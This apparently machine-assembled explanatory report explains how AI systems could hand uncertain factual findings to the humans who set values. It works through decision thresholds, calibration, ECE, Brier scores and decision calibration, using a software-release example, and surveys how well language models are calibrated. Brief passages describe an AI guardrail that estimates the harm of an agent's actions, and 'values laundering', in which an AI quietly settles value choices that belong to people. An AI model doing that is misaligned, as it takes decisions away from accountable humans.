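# How AI systems should report uncertain findings to the people who set the values

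## What does the AI hand over, and what does the human do with it?

Many decisions depend on both facts and values. Whether a frail patient should have surgery for a tumour, for example, depends on whether the tumour is malignant and on how much the patient minds pain, risk and lost time. One proposal for using artificial intelligence (AI) in such decisions is that the AI estimates the facts and people decide how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The value-setter is the person or body that judges the outcomes, such as a patient, a safety panel or a parliament. A finding is a claim of fact that the AI passes to the value-setter.

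The AI is rarely certain of its findings. For example, a scan may be blurred, or software tests may cover only part of the program. Each finding should therefore come with a statement of uncertainty. The form of that statement, its accuracy and the way people read it can all change the decision, even when nobody disputes the values.

Part of this arrangement is already routine where one AI judges another's work. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI systems that search the web and write reports, a language model marks each report pass or fail on a list of criteria. Human annotators weighted the criteria beforehand, and the score is the weighted share of passes. People set the values and the AI reports the facts, but the AI doesn't report how sure it is, so a pass it was barely sure of counts as much as an obvious one.

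### Why people propose the split

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates prediction, which yields information about the state of the world, from judgement, which means working out what each action would be worth in each state. Its example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit-card payment. The choice would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. Since it doesn't, it needs the probability of fraud, which a machine can estimate, and it needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief. The economists assume that only people can judge how bad each mistake would be, because an AI has no way to infer values that exist in people's heads.

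The claim that AI can't set the weights is no longer much of a reason to leave them to people. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a method in which a language model also weights the criteria, by comparing them two at a time. The method's verdicts matched reference preferences better than equal weighting did, by up to 5.79%, though the paper concedes that the model may lack the knowledge to weigh criteria in fields such as healthcare.

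Better reasons for leaving value judgments to people concern who ought to make them. The essay *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* predicts that the best AI will eventually beat people on fact-based questions, with or without human help. It leaves to people the questions where values conflict, such as immigration policy, because these have no single right answer, so a machine can't be more accurate about them. For public decisions, Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a law article on AI in American government agencies, argues that choices such as how to weigh drug safety against patient access also need democratic approval, which no technical system can provide however capable it is. An AI that settles them anyway risks what he calls "values laundering", in which a contestable choice passes for a neutral calculation. He would have the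 AI lay out the trade-off instead. In his sketch, a legislator's aide could ask an AI about a proposed rule and learn that its benefits exceed its costs only if one values a statistical life at a certain sum and discounts future harm at a certain rate. The aide could then see how the conclusion changes under other assumptions.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes users who appear to repeatedly ask the AI for moral judgements and accept them without reasoning for themselves. These are the study's most severe cases, so they do not show how common the habit is.

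There is some evidence on whether finding facts and setting values can be separated in practice. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, specificity and correctness. When two models preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on the attributes 85.9% of the time, excluding two models that were badly swayed by the order of the answers. Much of the disagreement came from how the models weighted the attributes. One gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and another gave more to following instructions. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a small set of cases. However, the average somewhat overstates how well the two jobs separate. On factual accuracy, the attribute that matters most for a fact-finder, models that disagreed overall agreed only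 64.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some critics also deny that facts and values separate so neatly.

The most developed design along these lines is the "Scientist AI", described by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, may do harm that nobody asked for, so they propose a second AI, without goals of its own, as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the second AI estimates the probability of various harms that could follow. Whether the action goes ahead depends on "our risk tolerances", which people supply.

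In a later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how to keep values out of the estimates. The training data would mark most ordinary sources as records of what someone asserted, so "red is the best colour" enters as the fact that a certain person said so. The predictor returns only probabilities. Separate code, with criteria that auditors can inspect, withholds an answer when the predicted probability of harm from giving it exceeds the probability from holding back by more than a set limit. The paper gives requirements for sorting facts from assertions, but no finished algorithm.

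### The release example

For example, a company is about to publish a new version of its software. An AI has reviewed the code, which another AI may have written, and reports the probability that the release will expose customer records. A panel at the company sets the values and uses this probability to decide whether to release the version now or delay it. The panel has already rated how bad each mistake would be, giving 9 to releasing a faulty version and 1 to delaying a sound one.

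| | The version is faulty | The version is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 | 0 |
| Delay | 0 | 1 |

The 9 is how much worse it is to release than to delay when the version is faulty, and the 1 is how much worse it is to delay than to release when it is sound. Losses that occur either way are left out, so the zeros don't mean that a correct decision has no losses. The unit doesn't matter. It could be a hundred thousand dollars or a more abstract measure of harm, and 90 and 10 would work as well as 9 and 1.

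Let *p* be the probability that the version is faulty. Releasing it costs 9 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is 9*p*. Delaying costs 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. The panel does better to delay when

9*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, 10*p* > 1, that is, *p* > 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

This 10% is the panel's decision threshold, the probability above which its own weights favor a different action. At a risk of 15%, the expected loss is 1.35 from releasing and 0.85 from delaying, so the panel delays. At 5%, the figures are 0.45 and 0.95, so it releases. In general, if a wrong release has a loss of *R* and a wrong delay has a loss of *D*, the threshold is *D*/(*D* + *R*).

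The AI supplies only *p* in the formula, so people who accept its estimate can still reach different decisions. Suppose a month later the company faces the same choice over a version that also closes a security hole attackers are already using. The panel now rates the harm of delaying a sound version at 3 instead of 1, which moves the threshold to 3/(3 + 9) = 25%. If the AI again reports 15%, the panel should release, because the expected harm is 1.35 from releasing and 2.55 from delaying. A hospital that rates a leak of patient records at 99 and a needless delay at 1 has a threshold of 1%, so it would delay even if the AI reported 5%.

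Industries with long experience of danger set such limits before anyone estimates the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. For the misuse of AI, such as help with cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends limits based on expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity much as the 9*p* above does.

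A threshold also implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even when nobody has written this down. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts an AI system for use because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. If that score is a probability of failure, the limit implies that a wrong deployment is three times as bad as a wrong refusal. People may want an AI's help in working out such a limit. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) finds that reasonable under clear guidance, but suggests that an accountable human might still need to accept or reject the result.

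### Three reports of the same risk

Suppose the first panel, with its threshold of 10%, is considering a version whose true risk is 15%. The AI could honestly report "no defect found", "probably safe" or "15%".

If the AI reports "no defect found", the panel will most likely release the version. But the phrase fits a 1% risk and a 40% risk equally well, depending on how hard the AI looked. It may also hide a threshold. If the AI flags only versions it considers more likely faulty than sound, its threshold is 50%, which is right for a panel that considers releasing a faulty version and holding back a sound one equally bad. This panel considers releasing a faulty version nine times as bad, and the AI's threshold ignores that. If we count each sound version held back as a loss of 1, releasing a hundred versions that each have a 15% risk would lead to an average loss of 135, compared with 85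 for holding them all back.

The panel needs to know whether the chance that the version is sound lies above or below 90%. The chance is 85%, so "probably safe" is accurate, but it doesn't tell the panel which side of 90% the chance is on. A member who takes "probably" to mean 95% will vote to release, and one who takes it to mean 80% will vote to delay, even though they share the same weights and have read the same words.

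The panel can conclude from the AI's 15% estimate that it should delay. The panel with the urgent security fix can use the same estimate to decide to release. If either panel later changes its mind about how harmful delaying or releasing would be, it doesn't need to consult the AI again.

One might instead tell the AI the costs and let it return "release" or "delay". If the AI did the sum correctly, the decision would be the same. Language models do respond to stakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three of them simple either-or tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and all three shifted their answers in the expected direction when the prompt described one answer as high-risk. But a shift in the right direction doesn't show that a model can weigh the costs at exactly nine to one. When Cao and colleagues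 put their chosen criteria into a model's instructions, this gave them no direct control over the weights; in one model the verdicts improved while the fitted weights moved further from the target. A panel that receives only "delay" also cannot tell whether the facts or the weights produced it.

### What an AI can report, and how the hand-over fails

The simplest kind of finding is a probability for a claim, such as 15%. The claim has to define the event and the period it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, while the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year is much higher. A harm with a one in ten thousand chance per use has a 63% chance of happening at least once over ten thousand independent uses.

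An AI can also report a distribution over a quantity, such as the number of records a leak would expose, with a probability for each range. The panel's figure of 9 implicitly depends on this distribution. If four leaks in five are small and count as 3, and the fifth is large and counts as 33, the average is 9. If half of them are large, the average is 18 and the threshold falls to about 5%. When the outcome is a category rather than a number, the distribution is a list of categories with their probabilities. In a radiology report that Agrawal and colleagues reproduce, a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. The physician then has to judge what a biopsy would be worth in each of the three cases.

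Finally, an AI can report how strong it thinks the evidence behind a finding is. An estimate of 15% exceeds a 10% threshold whether it comes from a full run of tests or is a guess from past releases, but if it is a guess, the panel might sensibly order the tests before deciding. Servajean and Servajean say an AI should ideally explain where its uncertainty comes from, so that people can see whether and how they could reduce it.

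The hand-over can fail because the report is wrong. If the true risk is 15% and the AI reports 5%, the panel calculates correctly but releases a version it should have held. Overstating the risk may do no damage here. A report of 30% still leads this panel to delay, as it should, but it would wrongly lead the panel whose threshold is 25% to delay too. So how much accuracy a value-setter needs depends partly on where the threshold lies. The usual standard is calibration, which means that about 15% of the claims an AI rates at 15% prove true.

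The hand-over can also fail when people misread an accurate report. Suppose the AI reports 15%, but a panel member hears "85% safe" and remembers "safe", and the version is released. The company's expected loss is the same 0.5 as when the AI reported 5%, and a better-calibrated AI would not have prevented it.

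## When are an AI's probabilities accurate enough to decide on?

A single release can't show whether 15% was the right number, because the version could turn out faulty or sound at that level of risk. To judge the AI's probabilities, the panel has to compare many of its reports with what happened.

The standard for that comparison is calibration, which means that the event should happen in a fraction *p* of the cases to which the AI assigns probability *p*. In symbols, P(event | report = *p*) = *p* for every *p* that the AI reports.

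Calibration matters to value-setters because the losses they calculate from calibrated reports will, on average, match the losses they incur. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that someone who sees only calibrated reports can't do better, on average, than to take each one at face value, whatever their weights. This guarantee holds on average across cases and doesn't cover the particular version being decided on.

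### Comparing reports with outcomes

Suppose the company runs the AI on 200 old versions whose faults are now known, and the AI gives each version one of three probabilities.

| AI's report | Versions | Faulty | Share faulty | Error in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 7 points too low |
| 30% | 70 | 14 | 20% | 10 points too high |
| 50% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 points too low |

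A reliability diagram plots this table, with the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that came true on the vertical axis. A calibrated AI's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 5% and 50% are above it, because the AI understated those risks, and the point for 30% is below it.

Points also stray from the diagonal by chance. If the versions rated 5% really had a 5% risk, a hundred of them would contain 12 or more faulty ones less than 1% of the time, so that error is probably not due to chance. With only twenty versions, the company could easily have missed it. Even if the true risk were 12%, a group of twenty would contain at most one faulty version nearly three times in ten, and one is the number expected at a 5% risk. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) draw a band around the diagonal in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* to show how far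 a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each group, take the gap between the average report and the share of cases that came true, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of cases in group *k*, *N* is the total number of cases, *p*ₖ is the average reported probability in the group and *o*ₖ is the share that came true. For the table, this is 0.50 × 0.07 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the reports are off by 10 percentage points on average.

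In practice an AI may report 4%, 5% and 6.5%, each only a few times, so whoever checks it has to sort similar reports into groups, or bins. The choice of bins changes the answer. Suppose the checker puts the 5% and 30% reports into one bin. It holds 170 versions with an average report of 15.3%, and 26 of them, again 15.3%, are faulty. The errors cancel, and the ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.03 although every report is the same as before. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes this hazard, and Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that averaging within bins can hide error but never add to it. In their most extreme construction the binned error is zero and the real one is at least 0.49, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They also found the effect in an ordinary image classifier. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be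 about 0.02, and finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They average the squared gaps and take the root, but they report the same pattern for ECE.)

Very fine bins exaggerate an AI's calibration error. If its 30% reports are exactly right, the observed frequency in a bin of 70 cases will still differ from 30% by about 4 points on average, and in a bin of 10 cases by about 11. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the signs of these chance gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that even a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets an ECE above zero. According to Simeone, no choice of bins can both average away the noise and show where the errors are.

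Dimitriadis and colleagues sorted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from three months of 2016, into 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different reliability diagrams. They propose letting the data choose the bins, assuming that rain doesn't become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Their procedure goes through the forecast probabilities from lowest to highest and pools neighbours whenever the higher one has a lower observed frequency of rain, repeating this until the frequencies never fall. For forecasts built from 52 runs of a European weather model, it pooled everything from about 17% to 38% into one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and everything from about 40% to 81% into another, where it rained 48.1% of the time. Two analysts who use this procedure on the same data will get the same diagram, which isn't guaranteed when each picks the bins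 by hand.

Simeone notes that when a report covers several categories, ECE as usually computed checks only the probability of the most likely one. In the radiology report with a 66.6% chance of a benign mass and a 33.3% chance of a malignant one, it would check only the 66.6%, but the physician deciding on a biopsy also needs the 33.3% to be accurate.

### The Brier score, and what calibration leaves out

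The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong every time. In the table, each of the 12 faulty versions rated 5% adds 0.95² = 0.9025 to the total, and each of the 88 sound ones adds 0.05² = 0.0025, which makes 11.05 for that group. The other groups add 11.90 and 7.50. Dividing the total of 30.45 by 200 gives a score of 0.152.

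The American meteorologist who devised it, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that wouldn't tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. Suppose an AI believes the risk is *q* and reports *p*. The score it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the AI does best by reporting *p* = *q*. An AI that believes 15% and says so expects 0.1275, and if it rounds down to "no risk" it expects 0.15. (Brier's original formula also counted the squared error for "no rain", so his scores are double today's.)

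This is one reason *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure for language models. Its questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. A model with a higher score has done worse than an honest guesser.

The score mixes two qualities that a value-setter will want to keep apart. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes as

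Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

where *ō* is the share of all cases in which the event happened. Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, so a lower value is better. Resolution is higher when the AI's different numbers go with different outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and the AI can't change it.

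In the table, 47 of the 200 versions are faulty, so *ō* is 23.5%. The calibration error is 0.0120, the resolution is 0.0395 and the uncertainty is 0.1798, so the score is 0.0120 − 0.0395 + 0.1798 = 0.1523. In Siegert's derivation, the calibration error is the amount by which the score would improve if the company replaced each of the AI's numbers with the observed share. Here 5% would become 12%, 30% would become 20% and 50% would become 70%, and the score would improve to 0.1403. The resolution is how much better this corrected score is than that of a forecaster who always gives the average rate. The parts add up exactly only if the reports within each group are identical, so binning different reports together leaves a remainder.

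An AI that reports 23.5% for every version is perfectly calibrated, since 23.5% of the versions it rates 23.5% are faulty. But it gives faulty and sound versions the same probability, so its resolution is zero and it is nearly useless. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a starker example, with two equally common kinds of case whose true rates are 90% and 10%. An AI that always reports 50% is calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than that of an AI that reports 90% for one kind and 10% for the other.

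The panel with the urgent security fix gives a weight of 9 to releasing a faulty version and 3 to delaying a sound one, so it holds back any version with more than a 25% chance of being faulty. If the AI reports 23.5% for every version, the panel releases all 200, including the 47 faulty ones, for a loss of 423. If the AI gives the corrected reports of 12%, 20% and 70%, the panel holds back the 30 versions reported at 70% and releases the rest. It then loses 234 on the 26 faulty versions it releases and 27 on the 9 sound ones it delays, 261 in all.

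Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor resolution. Anyone with enough past outcomes can relabel an AI's 5% as 12% without modifying the AI. But relabelling changes only the reported probabilities, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that it can't recover a distinction the AI left out of them. They also warn that the average of several calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated, so a panel that averages three AIs' forecasts has to check the average against outcomes too.

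The usual comparison with the average rate can also overstate a forecaster's skill. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperature, using a counterpart of the Brier score for quantities. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average, but 0.043 when measured against a simple prediction from the previous summer, which already picks up some of the warming trend. If a company already knows that big updates are riskier than small ones, it should ask how much the AI adds to that knowledge.

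### Errors that change the decision

Neither ECE nor the Brier score takes the panel's threshold into account, though the threshold determines which errors lead to worse decisions. The first panel, which delays versions with a risk above 10%, releases the 100 versions that the AI rated 5%. Their true risk is 12%, so releasing one has an expected loss of 9 × 0.12 = 1.08, compared with 0.88 for delaying it. The AI's error therefore adds 0.20 to the expected loss for each release.

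The error in the 50% reports is nearly three times as large as the error in the 5% reports, but it doesn't change the panel's decision, because the panel holds those versions back at 50% and would also hold them back at 70%. Even so, the 30 versions rated 50% contribute 0.0060 to the Brier score's calibration error, while the 100 versions rated 5% contribute 0.0025.

If the true risk is *q*, this panel's expected loss is 10 × (*q* − 10%) higher from releasing than from delaying. An error in the reported risk therefore increases the expected loss only when the report and the true risk fall on opposite sides of 10%, and the increase is ten times the distance from the true risk to 10%. Reporting 9% adds 0.10 if the true risk is 11%, and 3 if it is 40%. A tiny error can therefore change the decision, but it can't add much to the expected loss.

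When an error changes the decision, the threshold lies between the report and the truth, so the truth is no further from the threshold than it is from the report. This limits the damage. In the table, with the three reports kept separate, the ECE of 0.10 means that the panel loses at most 1.00 per version by trusting the AI. The actual loss is 0.10, because only the 5% reports do any harm. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) credits Kleinberg and colleagues with the general result that any decision-maker who trusts a forecaster loses at most a small multiple of its ECE. A low ECE is therefore reassuring if the checker has measured it properly, but a high one may or may not matter.

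A better Brier score gives no such assurance, because the AI that scores better can still be less useful to a particular panel. The AI in the table scores 0.152, which is better than the 0.180 of an AI that always reports 23.5%. But the first panel would do better with the constant report. It would delay every version, including the 153 sound ones, for a loss of 153. With the AI's varied reports, it would release 12 faulty versions and delay 65 sound ones, for a loss of 173. The panel with the 25% threshold would do better with the varied reports, which give it a loss of 303 instead of 423.

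One approach, from Hu and Wu (2024) in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, is to measure miscalibration as the largest gain that any decision-maker could get from correcting the forecasts. In their example, half the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%, but the events happen 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. Someone who acts when the probability is above 50% loses nothing by trusting these forecasts, but someone whose threshold is 30% or 70% will make the wrong decision on half of them.

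### Calibrated enough for the choice at hand

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) takes the user's point of view further with a condition called decision calibration. It requires reports to be right on average within each group of cases where they lead to the same action. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) states the condition as reports that are unbiased given the action they prompt.

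The first panel has two such groups. In the 100 versions it releases, the average report is 5% and the true share is 12%, so the AI fails. In the 100 versions it delays, the average report is 36% and the true share is 35%. The reports of 30% and 50% are both far from the true shares, in opposite directions, but that doesn't matter to a panel that would delay all these versions anyway.

With decision calibration, users can't do better by applying another threshold to the same reports, and they can work out in advance how much they will lose. The first panel gets neither benefit. From the AI's numbers, it would expect to lose 45 on the versions it releases and 64 on those it delays, 109 in total, but it loses 173.

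Zhao and colleagues tested an AI that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions, for a hospital that must decide whether to treat. The hospital's actual loss was generally much larger than the AI's probabilities implied. Their correction procedure groups the AI's reports by the action each would lead to and searches for the grouping with the largest average errors. It then shifts the reports in each group by that group's average error, and repeats. Afterwards, the predicted loss nearly matched the actual loss. The decisions, tested with 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the hospital could predict its losses more accurately.

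Decision calibration needs less data than full calibration. With seven conditions and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 8,008 possible reports, and full calibration means checking each one the AI uses. Decision calibration needs data in proportion to a modest power of the number of conditions and actions. For a single yes-or-no event, this advantage disappears if the AI's probabilities must work for every possible threshold for acting. Decisions at a threshold just below 30% differ from those at a threshold just above it only when the AI reports 30%, so the 30% reports must be accurate by themselves.

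A decision-calibrated AI is therefore safe only for the weights its makers had in mind. Suppose they raise the 5% reports to 12% and leave the others alone. The first panel now makes the best decisions that the reports allow. The panel with the 25% threshold still delays the 70 versions that the AI rates 30%, though their true risk is 20% and releasing them would lower the expected loss by 0.60 each. If value-setters can change their minds, or several of them use the same AI, the AI needs a separate check at each threshold they might adopt. An AI that always reports the average rate also passes the decision-calibration test, so passing is not evidence of resolution.

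### Calibration within groups

Calibrated probabilities can still be wrong for a recognisable kind of case. Suppose an AI gives each of a set of versions a 15% chance of being faulty, and 15% of them are. Half of them change the payment code and have a 25% risk, while the other half change only the help pages and have a 5% risk. The panel delays them all. For each help-page version, the expected loss from delaying is 0.95, compared with 0.45 from releasing it. Any panel member who knows which kind of version they are deciding on has reason to distrust the 15%.

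Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires an AI's reports to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Researchers adopted it as a standard of fairness, since an AI can be calibrated for patients as a whole while understating the risk for older women. Zhao and colleagues describe it as covering any group that a computation of limited size can identify, not just a short list of legally protected groups. They modelled their own repair procedure on the method for achieving multicalibration, but they acknowledge that decision calibration doesn't serve the same purpose, because it assumes that people act on the report alone.

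Checking each kind of version separately again requires more data. If the AI has rated 200 versions at 15% and the company wants to check ten kinds, it has about 20 of each, which makes it hard to tell a 5% risk from a 12% risk.

### What a track record can't settle

Decisions about severe harms depend on small probabilities, which take many cases to check. Suppose the hospital with the 1% threshold wants evidence that the versions its AI rates below 1% are that safe. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* independent versions would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So it takes about 300 versions without a fault to support "at most 1%" with 95% confidence. If one has a fault, the number needed rises to about 470. All of these must be versions that the AI rated below 1%, which may be a small part of those it has rated.

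The number of failure-free cases needed to support an upper limit on a risk is roughly 3 divided by that limit. A limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases. American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion failure-free hours, so no regulator can confirm it by counting failures. When an AI reports a risk of one in a million, its past outcomes can rarely distinguish that from one in ten thousand, and for some thresholds that difference changes the decision.

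A record also describes only the conditions under which people collected it. Simeone separates a change in how common the event is from a change in the evidence it produces. Suppose a code scanner raises an alarm for 80% of faulty versions and 20% of sound ones. When 20% of versions are faulty, a version without an alarm has a risk of about 6%, and an AI that has learned to report 6% is calibrated. Then the company hires in a hurry and 40% of versions become faulty, which raises the risk for a version without an alarm to about 14%. The scanner works as well as before, but the AI still reports 6%, so the first panel releases versions that it should hold. The evidence itself would change if the programmers moved to a language that the scanner reads badly.

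Simeone suggests considering every set of conditions within some distance of the old one and choosing the action whose worst case is least bad. Someone then has to decide how far conditions may have moved. That figure has to come from new outcomes, not the old record, and for rare harms the count to 300 starts again.

Finally, people learn some outcomes late or never. Zhao and colleagues mention hospitals that can't follow up on all their patients. In the release example, if the company rewrites each version that the panel holds back, nobody learns whether the original would have exposed any records. The company then learns outcomes only for versions rated below 10%, so the AI's higher probabilities could all be far too high for years without anyone noticing. To find out, the company would have to put some of the held versions through full testing before rewriting them.

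When the truth can't be checked directly, people may compare the AI's probabilities with expert opinion, which contains errors of its own. If reviewers miss a third of all faults, a group with a true risk of 12% will appear to have a risk of 8%. An AI that correctly reports 12% will then seem to overstate the risk, and adjusting it to match the reviewers would move its reports to the wrong side of the panel's threshold.

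Some questions take too long to resolve for anyone to check the AI's answer, such as whether a store of nuclear waste will still be sealed in ten thousand years. The most anyone can do is test the AI on similar questions with known answers, assume that its accuracy carries over, and look for contradictions. An AI that puts the chance of a leak at 3% and the chance of no leak at 90% has made a mistake. Estimates of 3% and 97% would be consistent, but the true risk could still be 30%.

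## How well calibrated are current AI systems?

Most of the AIs that people now ask for findings are language models. The best of them give fairly accurate probabilities on short questions with known answers, but they are much too optimistic about whether they will succeed at long or difficult work. A model whose probabilities are accurate on one kind of task can be far off on another.

### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

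The simplest way to find out how confident an AI is in a finding is to ask it for a number. After reviewing the software version, the AI could add "confidence: 85%" to its verdict. This is easy to do, and it works on commercial models whose inner workings customers can't see. But a language model chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer 85% the first time and 70% the second. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that a single answer is therefore an unreliable sign of how confident the model is.

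The user can instead ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts, its confidence in Fincher counts as about 95%. Repetition averages out the randomness of any single answer, but it takes more compute and can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked a small Google model 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and all ten answers were wrong for 36.5% of the questions. If the ten wrong answers to a question match, this method would put the model's confidence at 100%.

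Agreement also depends on the temperature, *T*. The model gives every possible next word a score *x*, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(*x*/*T*). Suppose someone asks whether the version is faulty, and at a temperature of 1 the model answers "yes" 15% of the time and "no" the rest. At 0.5 it would answer "yes" 3% of the time, and at 2 about 30%. The panel with the 10% threshold would release the version at 0.5 and delay it at 2. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but add that even then nobody has explained why the spread of answers should track a model's confidence.

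The third way is to read the probability that the model assigns to "yes" before it writes anything. Researchers call this a token probability, where a token is a word or part of one. Many commercial providers don't disclose token probabilities. They also measure how likely a word is, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model may split its probability among "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", and it isn't clear how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

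Token probabilities are especially misleading after a model has reasoned in writing, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, it is very likely to write "C" next, even if its reasoning was weak. In the three older models where they could compare the two, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. Most recent measurements use stated confidence because every model can provide it.

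Much of what we know about AI calibration comes from research between 2022 and 2024. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, two 2022 studies found that models could state calibrated confidence when prompted in the right way. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often stated too much confidence, though more capable models did better. Companies have since replaced the models in those studies.

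### Short questions with known answers

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 new multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have met them in training. There were 50 spatial puzzles, 50 exact calculations, 50 questions about a particular word in a well-known text, and 50 about facts that a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question the model chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. The researchers ran the whole test three times.

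Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

A model can get a good Brier score partly by knowing the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and if it had stated 82.7% for every question, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its stated confidence also helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is a weak basis for comparing AI with people. On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to state 25% and guess right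 more often than that, so they tended to be underconfident.

Michael and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered test on eleven older models, from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law-school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

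To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers also had the models predict how long people would live. Given a person's sex and current age, each model guessed an age at death and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the real chances from American life tables. The models stated higher chances for wider ranges, but the increase was too small. On average, they stated 34.2% for guesses within one year, when the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

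Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this task. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models, and their stated chances had a 0.94 correlation with the real ones, compared with 0.48. The life tables may have been in some models' training data, so this accuracy may not carry over to quantities that nobody has tabulated. The other models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, which is too coarse to be much use to the hospital with the 1% threshold.

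### Long tasks

An AI that reviews software has to open files, run commands and combine the results. Sánchez (2026) tested a similar skill in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. He gave models from six companies a folder of invented financial documents and asked each model 41 questions, three times each. Most of the questions required linking facts from several documents.

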